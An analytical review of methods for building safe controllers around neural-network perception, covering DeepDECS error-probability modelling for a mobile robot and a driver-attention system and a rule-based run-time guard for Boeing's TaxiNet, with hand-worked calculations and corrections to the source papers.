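The paper's worked example does not follow its own formula. It divides each count by the number of inputs of that class in the same group, instead of by all inputs of that class, so it gives 2,302 / 2,482 = 0.93 where the formula gives 2,302 / 5,621 = 0.41. The value 0.93 is the probability of a correct prediction for a class-1 input that is known to have passed. Multiplying it by 0.44, the share of class-1 inputs that pass, gives 0.41. The example's four values for class 1 add up to 2, so they cannot be the probabilities of four alternative events. The DeepDECS software reads the raw counts,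 so the mistake probably affects only the printed example.

The example also prints 242 in one calculation where the matrix has 180. The matrix is right, because only 180 makes the row add up to 2,482 and the group to 28,843, and gives the printed result of 0.07.

The size of the test set is harder to explain. The paper describes the test set as the 20% of inputs not used for training, which would be about 4,000, half of them collisions. The preprint, *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022), describes 12,000 inputs in total, which would leave about 2,400 for testing. Neither figure fits 49,000 inputs with 11% collisions. But Calinescu and colleagues state that the example uses numbers from their actual evaluation, and the matrices reproduce the accuracies they report there for the network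 without verification, 91% on a collision course and 78% otherwise. The most likely explanation is a separately simulated test set that the paper does not describe.

The class mix does not affect the formula, but the size of the test set affects the precision of the estimates. The 0.03 probability of a missed collision that passes the check is based on 180 cases. With a test set of 4,000 and equal classes, it would be based on about 64.

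The class numbering also differs. The worked example uses class 1 for a collision course, but the paper's description of the data and the preprint both use class 2. The reported accuracies agree with the worked example. Anyone who reuses the data should check the numbering first, because swapping the labels would change the miss rate from 9% to 22%. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues provide the networks, datasets and models on their project page, *DeepDECS*, so others can repeat the count.

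### Two applications and four set-ups

The other application is a system for cars that drive themselves but may prompt the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and the controller selects which alerts to give. The network's inputs include eye movement, heart rate, the driver's other activities, and the car's speed and position in its lane. The data come from a study with human drivers in a simulator. A quarter of the data form the test set, and the rest were used for training, calibration and validation.

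Calinescu and colleagues tried four set-ups in each application: no verifier, the confidence check, the robustness check, and both checks. Such checks help only if many inputs pass them and the network is more accurate on those inputs. If only one input in a thousand passed a check, the controller would rarely have a reason to act differently.

For the robot, well over half of the test inputs passed at least one check in each of the three set-ups with verifiers. The same was true of the driver system with the confidence check and with both checks, but slightly under half of its inputs passed the robustness check alone. In all six cases the network was considerably more accurate on inputs that passed than on those that failed, though the robot's counts show that this gain can be uneven across classes.

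The share of inputs that pass the confidence check also depends on the mix of classes. In the robot example, 44% of the inputs on a collision course pass, compared with 61% of the others. If a quarter of all inputs were on a collision course, the overall share would fall from 59% to 57%, and if half were, it would fall to 52%. In a busier warehouse, a smaller share would pass even if the network's error rates within each class stayed the same.

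### When a second verifier adds information

A second verifier helps only if its results help predict errors that the first one misses. Among the all-clears that passed the confidence check, 180 were missed collisions and 25,095 were correct. If a second check rejected half of each group, the risk after an all-clear would remain 1.8% whether or not the input passed that check, so the result would give the controller no new information about risk. If it instead rejected 140 of the missed collisions and only 5,000 of the correct predictions, the risk would be 0.5% for inputs that passed both checks and 6.7% for those that the second check rejected.

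In general, the second verifier's answer is useless if, for any given prediction and answer from the first verifier, it is "true" equally often whatever the true class is. Even a verifier that separates right predictions from wrong ones well adds nothing if it accepts and rejects exactly the same inputs as the one already in use.

On a two-class network, both checks in DeepDECS compare the same number, the margin m between the two scores, with a threshold, although Calinescu and colleagues chose them because they verify qualitatively different properties. The calibrated confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−m / T)), where T is the temperature, so it reaches 0.8 when m is at least 1.39 × T. The Lipschitz certificate holds when m exceeds ε × L. If both checks use the same scores, every input that passes the stricter check also passes the other, so one of the four pass/fail groups is always empty.

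With T = 1, L = 40 and ε = 0.05, for example, the certificate requires a margin above 2, which corresponds to a calibrated confidence of 0.88. It therefore accepts exactly the inputs that a confidence threshold of 0.88 would accept. Using both checks on the robot's network sorts its predictions into three levels of confidence instead of two. This finer sorting can help the controller, but a second confidence threshold could provide the same benefit without a proof of robustness.

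In the preprint, Calinescu and colleagues report that every robot input that passed the robustness check also passed the confidence check. The group they then name as empty does not match this report, so it is unclear which check was stricter, but either way only three groups contained inputs. With three or more classes, the confidence depends on several margins at once, so either check can pass an input that the other fails. In the driver system, however, every input that passed the robustness check also passed the confidence check. Adding the robustness check there could not raise the share of inputs that passed at least one check, and could only divide the confident predictions further.

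This fits Calinescu and colleagues' observation that the resulting controllers improved much more with the first verifier than with the second. A check based on other evidence, such as a rule mined from the network's inner neurons, might add more than another threshold on the network's scores, but their experiments did not include such a check.

### A verifier that is always wrong

Because DeepDECS counts errors separately for each answer, it makes no difference whether "true" goes with correct or with incorrect predictions. Take the robot's network without the confidence check, and compare a verifier that always judges the prediction correctly with one that always judges it incorrectly. For inputs on a collision course, the probabilities are:

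| Verifier | Right prediction, "true" | Right prediction, "false" | Missed collision, "true" | Missed collision, "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The rows for the always-right and the always-wrong verifier contain the same numbers with "true" and "false" exchanged. In either case, the controller can identify every wrong prediction and, with only two classes, infer the true class. Calinescu and colleagues compare the always-wrong verifier to a weather service that is always wrong about whether it will rain. Its regular users would soon learn to expect the opposite of each forecast.

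The coin toss is useless, unlike the always-wrong verifier, even though it judges half of the predictions correctly and the always-wrong verifier judges none. It answers "true" equally often for right and wrong predictions, so the predictions it marks "true" have the same error rate as those it marks "false". A verifier that gives the same answer for every input is just as useless, because it leaves one of these groups empty. A Lipschitz certificate would behave this way on a network whose Lipschitz constant is so large that no input passes.

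A useless verifier does no harm to the probabilities either. When a new verifier splits a group in two, the probabilities of the two parts add up to the old one:

p_kk′(v,true) + p_kk′(v,false) = p_kk′v.

If the probabilities are exact, adding another verifier cannot make the best available controller worse, because the controller can take the same action for both of the verifier's answers and behave as it did before.

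Each additional verifier doubles the number of groups, so each group contains fewer test examples and the estimates become less precise. With three verifiers and three classes, an engineer has to estimate 72 numbers from one test set. The verifiers also have to run on every new input during operation. On an ordinary laptop, the confidence check alone took as little as 0.2 milliseconds per prediction, while both checks together took 110 milliseconds in the driver system.

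The counts are valid only for the network and verifier settings that produced them. If an engineer retrains the network or changes the confidence threshold or ε, inputs move between groups and all the matrices need recounting. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to such a case by quantifying the errors of an updated network and computing a new controller from them while the system runs.

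## From error probabilities to a controller with a safety guarantee

The probabilities p_kk′v describe single predictions, but the robot's requirements concern whole trips, so DeepDECS connects the two with a Markov chain, which models a system as a set of states with transition probabilities that depend only on the current state. An engineer first writes a chain in which the robot always detects correctly whether it is on a collision course. In stage two, a software tool adds the network's errors to this chain. In stage three, DeepDECS searches for controllers that meet the requirements in the expanded chain.

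### The chain with perfect perception

The robot's chain covers the trip from one waypoint to the next:

1. The robot looks for another moving agent, which Calinescu and colleagues call the collider. It finds one nearby with probability 0.8. If there is none, the robot drives on to the next waypoint.
2. If there is a collider, the robot is on a collision course with probability 0.25.
3. The controller decides whether to wait. It waits with probability x₁ on a collision course and x₂ otherwise.
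4. After a wait, the robot returns to step 1. If it doesn't wait, it drives on, and it collides if it is on a collision course.

The values 0.8 and 0.25 come from records of earlier trips. The chain is parametric because x₁ and x₂ have no fixed values, and each choice of these two numbers defines a different controller.

A state is a tuple (z, k, t, c), where z is the stage of the trip, k is the true class, t shows whether the system, the environment or the controller changes next, and c is the controller's latest decision. For the robot this gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, not all of which can occur. The chain also records time. Driving takes 9.95 time units on average, each wait adds 5, and proceeding on a collision course adds 2.57. Calinescu and colleagues estimate that an engineer who knows the modelling language can write such a chain within a few hours.

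### Adding the network's errors

A real controller has only the predicted class k′ and the verification result v, so the tool extends each state to (z, k, k′, v, t, c) and adjusts the transitions:

- On the system's turn, the probabilities stay as they were, and k′ and v keep their values.
- On the environment's turn, the tool multiplies the old probability of each true class k by p_kk′v, for every prediction k′ and result v.
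- On the controller's turn, the probability of each action may depend on k′ and v but not on k.

For the robot with the confidence check, step 2 has eight outcomes instead of two. The probability that the robot is on a collision course but gets an all-clear that passes the check is 0.25 × 0.032, or 0.8%. The probability that it is not on a collision course and gets an all-clear that passes is 0.75 × 0.579, or 43%. The controller has to treat both cases alike, but the chain keeps track of the true class because whether the robot collides depends on it. One verifier raises the number of combinations from 60 to 240, and two raise it to 480.

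By Theorem 1 in the paper, this construction is sound. The transition probabilities out of each state still add up to 1 because the p_kk′v for each true class do. The controller's decisions never depend on the true class.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* builds a similar chain around an existing controller. DeepDECS leaves the controller unspecified, so the same kind of chain can be used to design one.

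Multiplying by p_kk′v relies on the strong assumption that the network's errors depend only on the true class. The chain draws a new prediction at each check, regardless of earlier ones. With a miss rate of 9%, three misses in a row would then occur in fewer than one case in a thousand. If all three had the same cause, such as sunglasses that hide a driver's eyes, they could be almost as common as a single miss.

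### Requirements in temporal logic

DeepDECS expresses requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for statements about how a chain develops over time. The robot has one constraint:

P[¬collision U done] ≥ 0.9.

The U stands for "until", so the formula requires a probability of at least 0.9 that the robot avoids a collision until it is done. The two objectives are to maximise this probability and to minimise R_time[F done], the expected time until the robot is done, where F stands for "eventually".

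The objectives conflict, because a robot that waits more often collides less but takes longer. The result is a Pareto front, a set of controllers that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on the other. Someone then has to choose among them. Calinescu and colleagues see this choice as an advantage over reinforcement learning, which generally produces a single controller.

The constraint applies to one trip between waypoints. A controller with a 2.8% collision probability per trip meets it easily, but over ten independent trips the probability of avoiding every collision falls to about 76%. An engineer who needs 90% for a whole route has to set a stricter limit for each trip. In the preprint, Calinescu and colleagues required only a 0.75 probability of avoiding a collision. Even a robot that never waits would meet that requirement, since it collides on 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%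 of trips.

### The robot worked by hand

PRISM, the probabilistic model checker in DeepDECS, computes the value of each formula from the chain. The robot's chain is small enough to solve on paper. Let q₁ be the chance that the robot proceeds when it is on a collision course, and q₂ the chance that it proceeds when a collider is nearby but not on course to hit it. Each time the robot looks, there is no collider with probability 0.2, a collision course with probability 0.2, and a harmless collider with probability 0.6. Let C be the probability that the trip ends in a collision. The robot either collides now or waits and starts again, so

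C = 0.2·q₁ + (0.2·(1 − q₁) + 0.6·(1 − q₂))·C,

and therefore

C = 0.2·q₁ / (0.2 + 0.2·q₁ + 0.6·q₂).

The denominator, D, is the chance that the robot drives on after a given look. The expected number of waits is W = (1 − D) / D, and the expected time is 9.95 + 5·W + 2.57·C.

The values of q₁ and q₂ come from the error counts. If the robot proceeds on every all-clear, q₁ is the network's miss rate, 533 / 5,621 = 0.095, and q₂ is 33,666 / 43,379 = 0.776. If it proceeds only on all-clears that passed the confidence check, q₁ falls to 0.032 and q₂ to 0.579. The table below is an illustration derived from the published data, and Calinescu and colleagues do not report these results themselves.

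| The robot proceeds past a collider after | Collision probability | Expected waits | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction at all | 0% | 4.00 | 30.0 |
| All-clears that passed the check | 1.2% | 0.81 | 14.0 |
| Every all-clear | 2.8% | 0.46 | 12.3 |
| Every all-clear, and warnings that failed the check | 13.1% | 0.11 | 10.8 |
| Every prediction | 20.0% | 0 | 10.5 |
| 73% of all-clears, chosen at random without the check | 2.5% | 0.81 | 14.0 |
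| Perfect knowledge that the way is clear | 0% | 0.25 | 11.2 |

Using the check to decide when to wait cuts the collision probability from 2.8% to 1.2% and adds about 1.7 units of time to the trip. Some of that reduction could come from waiting more often. The random controller isolates this effect because it waits just as often but has no verifier, and it still collides on 2.5% of trips. Random waiting rejects safe and dangerous all-clears in equal proportion, so the risk after each remaining all-clear is unchanged. To reach 1.2% by random waiting, the robot would have to wait about 2.5 times per trip, and the trip would take 22.6 units instead of 14.0.

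For a given q₁, a higher q₂ lowers both the collision probability and the time. The best controllers therefore accept predictions in order of increasing risk, starting with the all-clears that passed the check and ending with the warnings that passed it. They need to decide randomly for at most one of the four kinds of prediction. The first five rows of the table are the corner points of the trade-off between collision probability and time, and the first three satisfy the 0.9 constraint.

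The calculation assumes that a collision requires a collider, but the chain printed in the paper does not guarantee this. It counts a collision whenever the robot drives while k = 1, and k starts at 1 and keeps its old value when the robot finds no collider. The 20% of trips on which the first look finds nobody would therefore all count as collisions, and no controller could meet the 0.9 constraint. Calinescu and colleagues report controllers that do meet it, so the chain they analysed must differ from the printed one. The preprint numbers the classes the other way round, so the starting value may be left over from the preprint's numbering. Anyone who reuses the printed chain should reset k to "not on a collision course" when there is no collider.

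### Limits set by perfect perception

In the hand calculation, q₁ and q₂ were sums of p_kk′v over the predictions on which the robot proceeds. A lemma in the paper makes this step general. If a controller takes some action with probability x_k′v after prediction k′ and result v, it behaves exactly like a perfect-perception controller that takes the action in true class k with probability

x_k = Σ p_kk′v · x_k′v,

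where the sum runs over all predictions and verification results. The two controllers then give the same value for every PCTL formula about the original chain.

Theorem 2 follows directly. Each x_k in the formula is a weighted average of probabilities, so it is also a probability. Some controller with perfect perception can therefore match any performance that a controller can achieve with the network. This lets an engineer rule out impossible requirements before training a network. With perfect perception, the fastest collision-free robot needs 11.2 units of time per trip, so no network or verifier can meet a requirement to complete trips in 11 units without collisions.

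Theorem 3 shows that the converse fails whenever two true classes can lead to the same prediction with the same verification result. Because 180 of the robot's missed collisions passed the check, a controller that must never proceed on a collision course has to wait after every all-clear that passed, including the 25,095 correct ones. All four combinations of prediction and check result occur on collision courses, so the controller has to wait after every prediction until the collider is gone, and a trip takes 30 units (first row of the table). A verifier removes all of the unnecessary waiting only if its results always distinguish the classes.

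### Why an extra verifier never makes the best controller worse

Theorem 4 says that for any controller designed with n verifiers, there is an equally good one with n + 1. The proof constructs it by ignoring the new verifier. For each prediction k′ and old result v, the new controller uses the old probability whichever answer the extra verifier gives:

x_k′(v,true) = x_k′(v,false) = x_k′v.

By the lemma, its behaviour in true class k depends on the sum

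Σ (p_kk′(v,true) + p_kk′(v,false)) · x_k′v.

The two probabilities in brackets add up to p_kk′v, as they do whenever a verifier splits a group. The sum is therefore the old x_k, and the two controllers give the same value for every constraint and objective. A full search over the larger set of controllers includes this copy, so its best result is at least as good as before.

The theorem requires the network to stay the same. If an engineer retrains it to suit a robustness check, its error rates can change, and the groups would then no longer add up to the original rates.

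It also requires correct probabilities. When small groups make the estimates imprecise, the search tends to select controllers whose errors happen to be rare in the sample. The best controller's calculated performance cannot get worse, but the selected controller may perform worse in operation.

The third condition is that the search is exhaustive. A grid search over parameter values satisfies this in a limited sense, because the copied controller is on the new grid if the old controller was on the old grid. A heuristic search may miss the copy and every controller better than it. Finally, the chain does not include the time the verifier takes to run. If a slow check delayed the robot, the controller could not recover the lost time by ignoring the verifier's output.

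### Searching for controllers

With K classes and n verifiers, a controller that uses only the prediction and the verification results has K × 2^n parameters, so each added verifier doubles the number. Calinescu and colleagues varied each of the robot's waiting probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 11 values per parameter. Without a verifier, there are 11² = 121 controllers to check, and with one verifier there are 11⁴ = 14,641. Two verifiers would give eight parameters and 214 million controllers, but one of the four combinations of verification results never occurs for the robot's inputs, which leaves six parameters and 1.8 million controllers.

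For each combination, PRISM computes the probability of a collision-free trip and the expected time. The search discards combinations that violate the constraint and keeps those that no other combination beats. The resulting set approximates the true Pareto front, because the best waiting probability may lie between two grid values.

For larger problems, DeepDECS uses EvoChecker, a tool whose genetic algorithm repeatedly combines and alters the best controllers found so far. The model checker still evaluates every candidate, so a reported controller is guaranteed to meet its constraints in the chain, but the heuristic search can miss controllers with better trade-offs. Calinescu and colleagues cite earlier work in which EvoChecker closely approximated the Pareto front in spaces of more than 10⁸⁶ combinations. They have not yet tried DeepDECS on a network with many classes.

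### Controllers that remember earlier predictions

A DeepDECS controller uses the latest prediction and discards earlier ones. This loses no useful information in the robot's chain, because every wait leads to a new, independent draw of the collider. A driver's state of attention, however, lasts longer than one check, so two "inattentive" predictions in a row are stronger evidence of inattention than one.

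A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) can use such evidence. The controller keeps a belief, a probability for each possible true state, and updates it after every observation. Calinescu and colleagues considered this approach but chose the parametric chain because the POMDP model checkers available at the time could not handle such combinations of constraints and objectives.

*Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives* (Xuan and Wang, 2025) allows richer requirements on beliefs. It defines a temporal logic whose basic statements are linear inequalities on the belief. A task could require, for example, that the robot become at least 95% certain that the way is clear before crossing. The method combines the belief with an automaton that tracks progress through the task, so that completing the task means reaching a particular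 state. The combined model is too large to search in full, so Xuan and Wang use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on promising ones. They demonstrate the method on a drone-probing task and prove that it converges in probability to the best policy. This convergence holds only in the limit, whereas DeepDECS computes the value of each simpler controller before deployment.

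### The robot experiment

Calinescu and colleagues used two scores to compare the Pareto fronts of their four set-ups with the perfect-perception front. Inverted generational distance is the average distance from each point on the perfect-perception front to the nearest point on the front under study, so lower is better. Hypervolume is the area between the front and a reference point with the worst value for each objective, so higher is better. The table gives the scores from the preprint, and the published paper reports the same rankings.

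| Set-up | Robot: distance | Robot: hypervolume | Driver: distance | Driver: hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 0.20 | 9.83 | 300.16 | 831,000 |
| Confidence check | 0.14 | 10.00 | 48.35 | 893,000 |
| Robustness check | 0.13 | 10.01 | 77.85 | 852,000 |
| Both checks | 0.11 | 10.03 | 40.78 | 894,000 |

For the robot, either check alone reduces the distance to the perfect-perception front by about a third, with the robustness check doing slightly better. Using both reduces it by 45%. Hypervolume changes by at most 2%. The size of the scores suggests that they are computed in raw units. If so, time affects them much more than collision probability does, because time varies by several units along the front, while collision probability varies by less than 0.1 among the controllers that meet the published constraint. Halving a small collision risk, as in the hand calculation, would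 then hardly change either score.

The robustness check's small lead is weak evidence that robustness is the better signal for this robot. Both checks here apply a threshold to the same margin, so the robustness check may have done better only because its threshold was better placed.

The baseline was a designer who trusts every prediction. This designer can choose from the same controllers as DeepDECS without a verifier, but expects the wrong results from them. Calinescu and colleagues found the expected front too pessimistic, with only two points that met the constraint, and attributed this to the network's many false alarms. The error counts fit this explanation, since the network gives a warning for 39% of nearby colliders and only 25% are on a collision course. The designer would expect collisions on 32% of trips for a robot that never waits, when the true figure is 20%. The designer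 can also underestimate the risk. For a robot that proceeds on every all-clear, the designer would expect no collisions, but the hand calculation gives 2.8%.

Calinescu and colleagues also ran every Pareto-optimal controller in the robot simulator, on 100 journeys of each of three lengths (100, 1,000 and 10,000 waypoints). The differences between predicted and simulated results shrank rapidly as the journeys got longer. This supports the chain's simplifications, such as using a single average time for every wait, but it does not independently test the error probabilities, because the network's test data came from the same simulator.

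### The driver experiment

In the driver system, the chain checks attentiveness every four seconds, and the controller then switches each of three alerts (visual, acoustic and haptic) on or off, giving eight combinations. The probability that the driver becomes more or less attentive depends on which alerts are on.

The chain assigns a risk to each level of driver attentiveness and a nuisance value to each combination of alerts. The nuisance value is higher when the driver is already attentive. Over a 45-minute trip, expected risk must stay at or below 100 and expected nuisance at or below 6,000, and the search tries to minimise both. If the network mistakes an attentive driver for an inattentive one, the alerts annoy the driver needlessly, while the opposite mistake may leave a distracted driver with no alert.

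The confidence check helped much more than the robustness check here. It reduced the distance to the perfect-perception front by 84%, compared with 74% for the robustness check, and achieved nearly all of the gain in hypervolume. Adding the robustness check reduced the distance a little further, but the resulting front looked almost the same as the one from the confidence check alone. No point on the baseline's expected front met both constraints.

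The second check may help more than the search showed. The controller is deterministic, so each combination of prediction and verification result gets one of the eight alert settings. This gives 8³ = 512 possible controllers without a verifier, 8⁶ = 262,144 with one, and 8⁹, or about 134 million, with both checks and one empty group. EvoChecker evaluated at most 200,000 candidates in each set-up, less than 0.2% of the largest space. Its front with both checks is probably close to the best one, but only a longer search could show how close.

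### The cost of running the verifiers

The search happens once, before deployment. For the robot, it took less than an hour on a laptop in every set-up. For the driver system, Calinescu and colleagues gave it five hours on five processors of a computing cluster.

The verifiers, by contrast, add between 0.2 and 110.2 milliseconds to every prediction. The longest time, for running both the confidence and robustness checks in the driver system, is less than 3% of the four seconds between observations of the driver. Calinescu and colleagues compare it with a United Nations regulation that allows 30 seconds to establish that a driver is unavailable, which is over 270 times as long. But the robustness check takes almost all of the 110.2 milliseconds, and it improved the driver system's controllers only slightly once the confidence check was in place, so a designer with a tighter time limit could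 leave it out.

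## Rejecting inputs that fail a run-time check

DeepDECS builds a new controller around the verification results. An engineer who already has a trusted controller can instead leave it unchanged and put the check in front of it as a run-time guard. If an image fails the check, the system discards it and takes another. After M failures in a row, the system stops or hands control to a person.

Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed such a guard for Boeing's taxiing aircraft. They modelled the same aircraft and controller as two Markov chains, one with the guard and one without, so any difference in safety comes from the guard.

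### From camera images to a Markov chain

TaxiNet outputs two continuous numbers, but a confusion matrix requires discrete classes. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore divided the taxiway into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and the heading into three (left, straight and right), with "straight" covering about 11.7 degrees to either side. An estimate counts as correct if it falls in the same band as the true value. A position estimate can therefore count as correct when it is three metres off, and as wrong when it is a few centimetres off near a boundary.

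The error probabilities come from the 11,108 Boeing images. For the heading they are:

| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The network errs more often to the left, which Păsăreanu and colleagues think may be due to the camera's position. Overall, it gets the heading right on 70.0% of the images and the position right on 62.4%. Boeing began retraining the network after seeing the matrices.

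PRISM then computes the probability of each failure:

P=?[F |cte| > 8 m] and P=?[F |he| > 35°],

where cte is the cross-track error and he the heading error. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. A separate planner sets waypoints, and this system only steers from one to the next, so a small number of control steps is enough. The network's outputs are scaled to stay within the two limits, so it can never report that the aircraft has left the taxiway.

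### Why the guard uses mined rules

In principle, any fast check can serve as a guard, including one for local robustness or calibrated confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues give three reasons why they could not use an off-the-shelf check. TaxiNet is a regression model, so it has no predicted class whose stability or confidence a check could assess. Its neurons use the ELU function, which a verifier written only for ReLU networks cannot process. The researchers also had no access to the training data needed to retrain the network for a Lipschitz certificate.

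A run-time check can use mined rules to reject inputs. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that extracts such rules. It can mine rules for outcomes other than a wrong class, so it also works on regression models. For TaxiNet, the outcome was an estimate off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One rule combines eight conditions on seven neurons. For example, one neuron's output must be at or below −0.998, which is close to the minimum for an ELU. An image that satisfies any such rule fails the check. The system can test the conditions while the network is computing its estimate.

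TaxiNet's average errors exceed both limits, so bad estimates by this definition are probably common. The rules reject fewer than a fifth of the images, so they are likely to miss many of the bad estimates.

Prophecy keeps only the paths through the tree whose images all have the same label. Every rule is therefore 100% precise on the images it came from, but this is weak evidence of its precision on new ones. Gopinath and colleagues report a rule for misclassified images in a digit-recognition network whose precision fell to 80% on held-out images. For CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, the precision of a similar rule for cars and trucks fell to 36%. The published percentages correspond to 11 flagged images, 4 of which CLIP had misclassified. CLIP had misclassified about a third of all the held-out images, so the rule did little better than picking images at random.

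It therefore matters whether the TaxiNet rules came from the images used to evaluate them. In the appendix to the extended paper, Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they mined the rules on a separate set of 5,554 images. The evaluation set is exactly twice that size, at 11,108 images, so the two sets could be a two-to-one split of a larger collection, which fits the word "separate". The same numbers could also arise if they had reused half of the evaluation images. Even separate images can be very similar if they come from the same drive along the same taxiway, so the results may still make the rules look somewhat better than they are.

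### What the guard achieves

Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) pass the check. The study reports the accuracies for all images and for those that pass, and the accuracies for rejected images are calculated from these figures.

| | All images | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position correct | 62.4% | 65.8% | about 47% |
| Heading correct | 70.0% | 76% | about 42% |

The guard removes 25% of the wrong position estimates and about 34% of the wrong heading estimates. It also discards 13% of the correct positions and 11% of the correct headings. Rejecting the same number of images at random would remove 18% of each group, so the rules do better than chance, but not by much.

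Other run-time checks have better published results. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) compares Prophecy with two alternatives. One, SelfChecker, raises an alarm if most of the selected inner layers indicate a different class from the network's final answer. In its developers' tests on popular image datasets, it flagged 61% of wrong predictions and only 2% of correct ones. But Pinconschi and colleagues had difficulty reproducing the published results of both alternatives, even with the original software and data. They conclude that developing sound techniques will require much more work.

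Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the probabilities of failure as curves. The values below are calculated by hand from their published model and confusion matrices. (Anyone repeating the calculation should note that one count in the appendix, 2984, is a misprint for 2894.)

| Failure | Control steps | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the taxiway | 3 | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Leaving the taxiway | 9 | 7.1% | 4.1% |
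| Turning too far | 3 | 1.7% | 0.76% |
| Turning too far | 9 | 8.6% | 4.0% |

The guard roughly halves most of these probabilities, although it improves accuracy by only a few percentage points. An aircraft that starts on the centre line usually reaches an unsafe position only after several bad estimates in a row. If each error becomes a fifth less likely, as heading errors do, three in a row become about half as likely (0.8³ = 0.51).

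The remaining risk is far too high for an aircraft. An aircraft with a 4.1% chance of leaving the taxiway between two waypoints would leave it on about a third of journeys with ten such stretches. Boeing's system was at an early stage, and the company cared more about the trends than the exact values. The values are also point estimates, and the study computes confidence intervals for them over a shorter horizon.

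### One pass rate for every position

The chain uses a pass rate of 82.1% wherever the aircraft is. The appendix tables show that the true rate varies with position, from 78% on the centre line to 88% just to the right of it. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention that one could use a separate rate for each state.

This simplification hardly affects the probabilities of failure. In the chain, the aircraft does not move while the system takes new images, so the pass rate determines how many images the system needs (1.2 on average per accepted estimate) but not how accurate the accepted estimate is. The accuracy comes from a confusion matrix of the images that passed, which does distinguish between positions.

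The pass rate affects how often the system gives up. With M = 10, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. With the centre-line rate, the chance is about eight times as high but still tiny.

A real aircraft keeps moving between images. If it taxied at 5 metres per second and its camera took ten images per second, it would travel 5 metres on an old steering command during ten failed readings. With a heading 12 degrees off the centre line, it would drift about a metre sideways. A smaller M limits the drift but causes more interruptions. With M = 3, the system would give up on about 5% of nine-step stretches.

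### Ten failures in a row

The figure of 3 in 100 million also assumes that each image passes or fails independently. Fog or glare would break this assumption, because it would probably still be there in the next image, a tenth of a second later. Suppose conditions are so bad on 1% of occasions that every image fails. The overall pass rate could still be 82.1%, but ten failures in a row would occur on at least 1% of occasions, about 300,000 times as often as the chain predicts. The very small probability of aborting therefore mostly reflects the independence assumption, although Păsăreanu and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the fail-safe mechanism is effective.

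A guard should hand over to the pilot in fog, as long as the pilot is ready to take over that often. A condition that makes the estimates inaccurate while the images still pass the check is more dangerous. Like the DeepDECS chain, this chain ignores the fact that the same condition can affect successive steps. It also draws the position and heading errors separately, although one bad image can affect both.

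*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* divides Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and analyses the loop without a guard. The network gets the heading right on 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. On dark images of an aircraft on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, it gives the correct answer 499 times and reports a turn to the left 621 times. Another image taken in the same darkness would probably produce the same error.

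For an aircraft that very probably starts centred and straight, the probability of failure over 40 time steps is at most 3.0% if the lighting stays bright and 55.1% if it stays dark. If the chain redraws the lighting at every step, as the original study in effect does, the result is 30.7%. The two heading accuracies imply that about 43% of the images are bright. If the same share of journeys were bright throughout, the average over all journeys would be about 33%, so the independence assumption gets the average nearly right, but 30.7% is badly wrong for any particular journey.

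The guard cannot have solved this problem, because about 57% of the images are dark and it rejects only 18% of all images. Even if every rejected image were dark, more than two thirds of the dark images would still pass.

Other run-time checks could cover some of these gaps. *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* suggests using robustness certifiers to catch manipulated images, and detectors to catch images unlike the test data. These detectors might not flag dark images, though, because the test data contain many of them.

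### Watching the sequence of estimates

Pasareanu also describes a monitor that checks the sequence of estimates instead of individual images. A tool analyses the controller and the aircraft, allowing the network to return any estimate, and works out which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft safe. During operation, the monitor stops the system as soon as the actual estimates depart from these sequences. Mitra and colleagues explain that the monitor has no access to the true state, so the tool has to express the safe sequences in terms of estimates alone. This is possible because the controller acts only on the estimates, so from a known starting position they determine the steering commands and hence where the aircraft can go.

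The monitor accepts errors in the network's estimate if the resulting command is still safe. For example, if the aircraft is to the right of the centre line and turned to the right, the monitor accepts an estimate that it is right of the line and pointing straight. The guarantee uses no error probabilities, so fog and darkness cannot invalidate it, but it relies on an accurate model of the aircraft's motion. An inaccurate network would also make the monitor stop the aircraft often.

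### Rejection compared with a controller that sees the result

A system that rejects images does the same thing after every failed check, whatever the network predicted, while a DeepDECS controller can take the prediction into account. If the controller's possible actions include "take another reading", rejecting every image that fails a check is one of the policies it can follow. With correct probabilities and a full search, the best DeepDECS controller with this action is therefore at least as good as the system that rejects images.

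Rejecting every input that fails a check can discard useful information. For the mobile robot, an all-clear that fails the confidence check is much less risky than a warning that fails it, but a robot that waits after every failed check treats the two alike. A robot that also proceeds on failed all-clears collides more often but finishes its trips sooner. Some designers may prefer this faster robot or a mixture of the two behaviors, but rejection rules out both. For TaxiNet, almost half of the position estimates from rejected images are correct. Instead of ignoring these estimates, a controller could slow down or steer more gently when it receives them.

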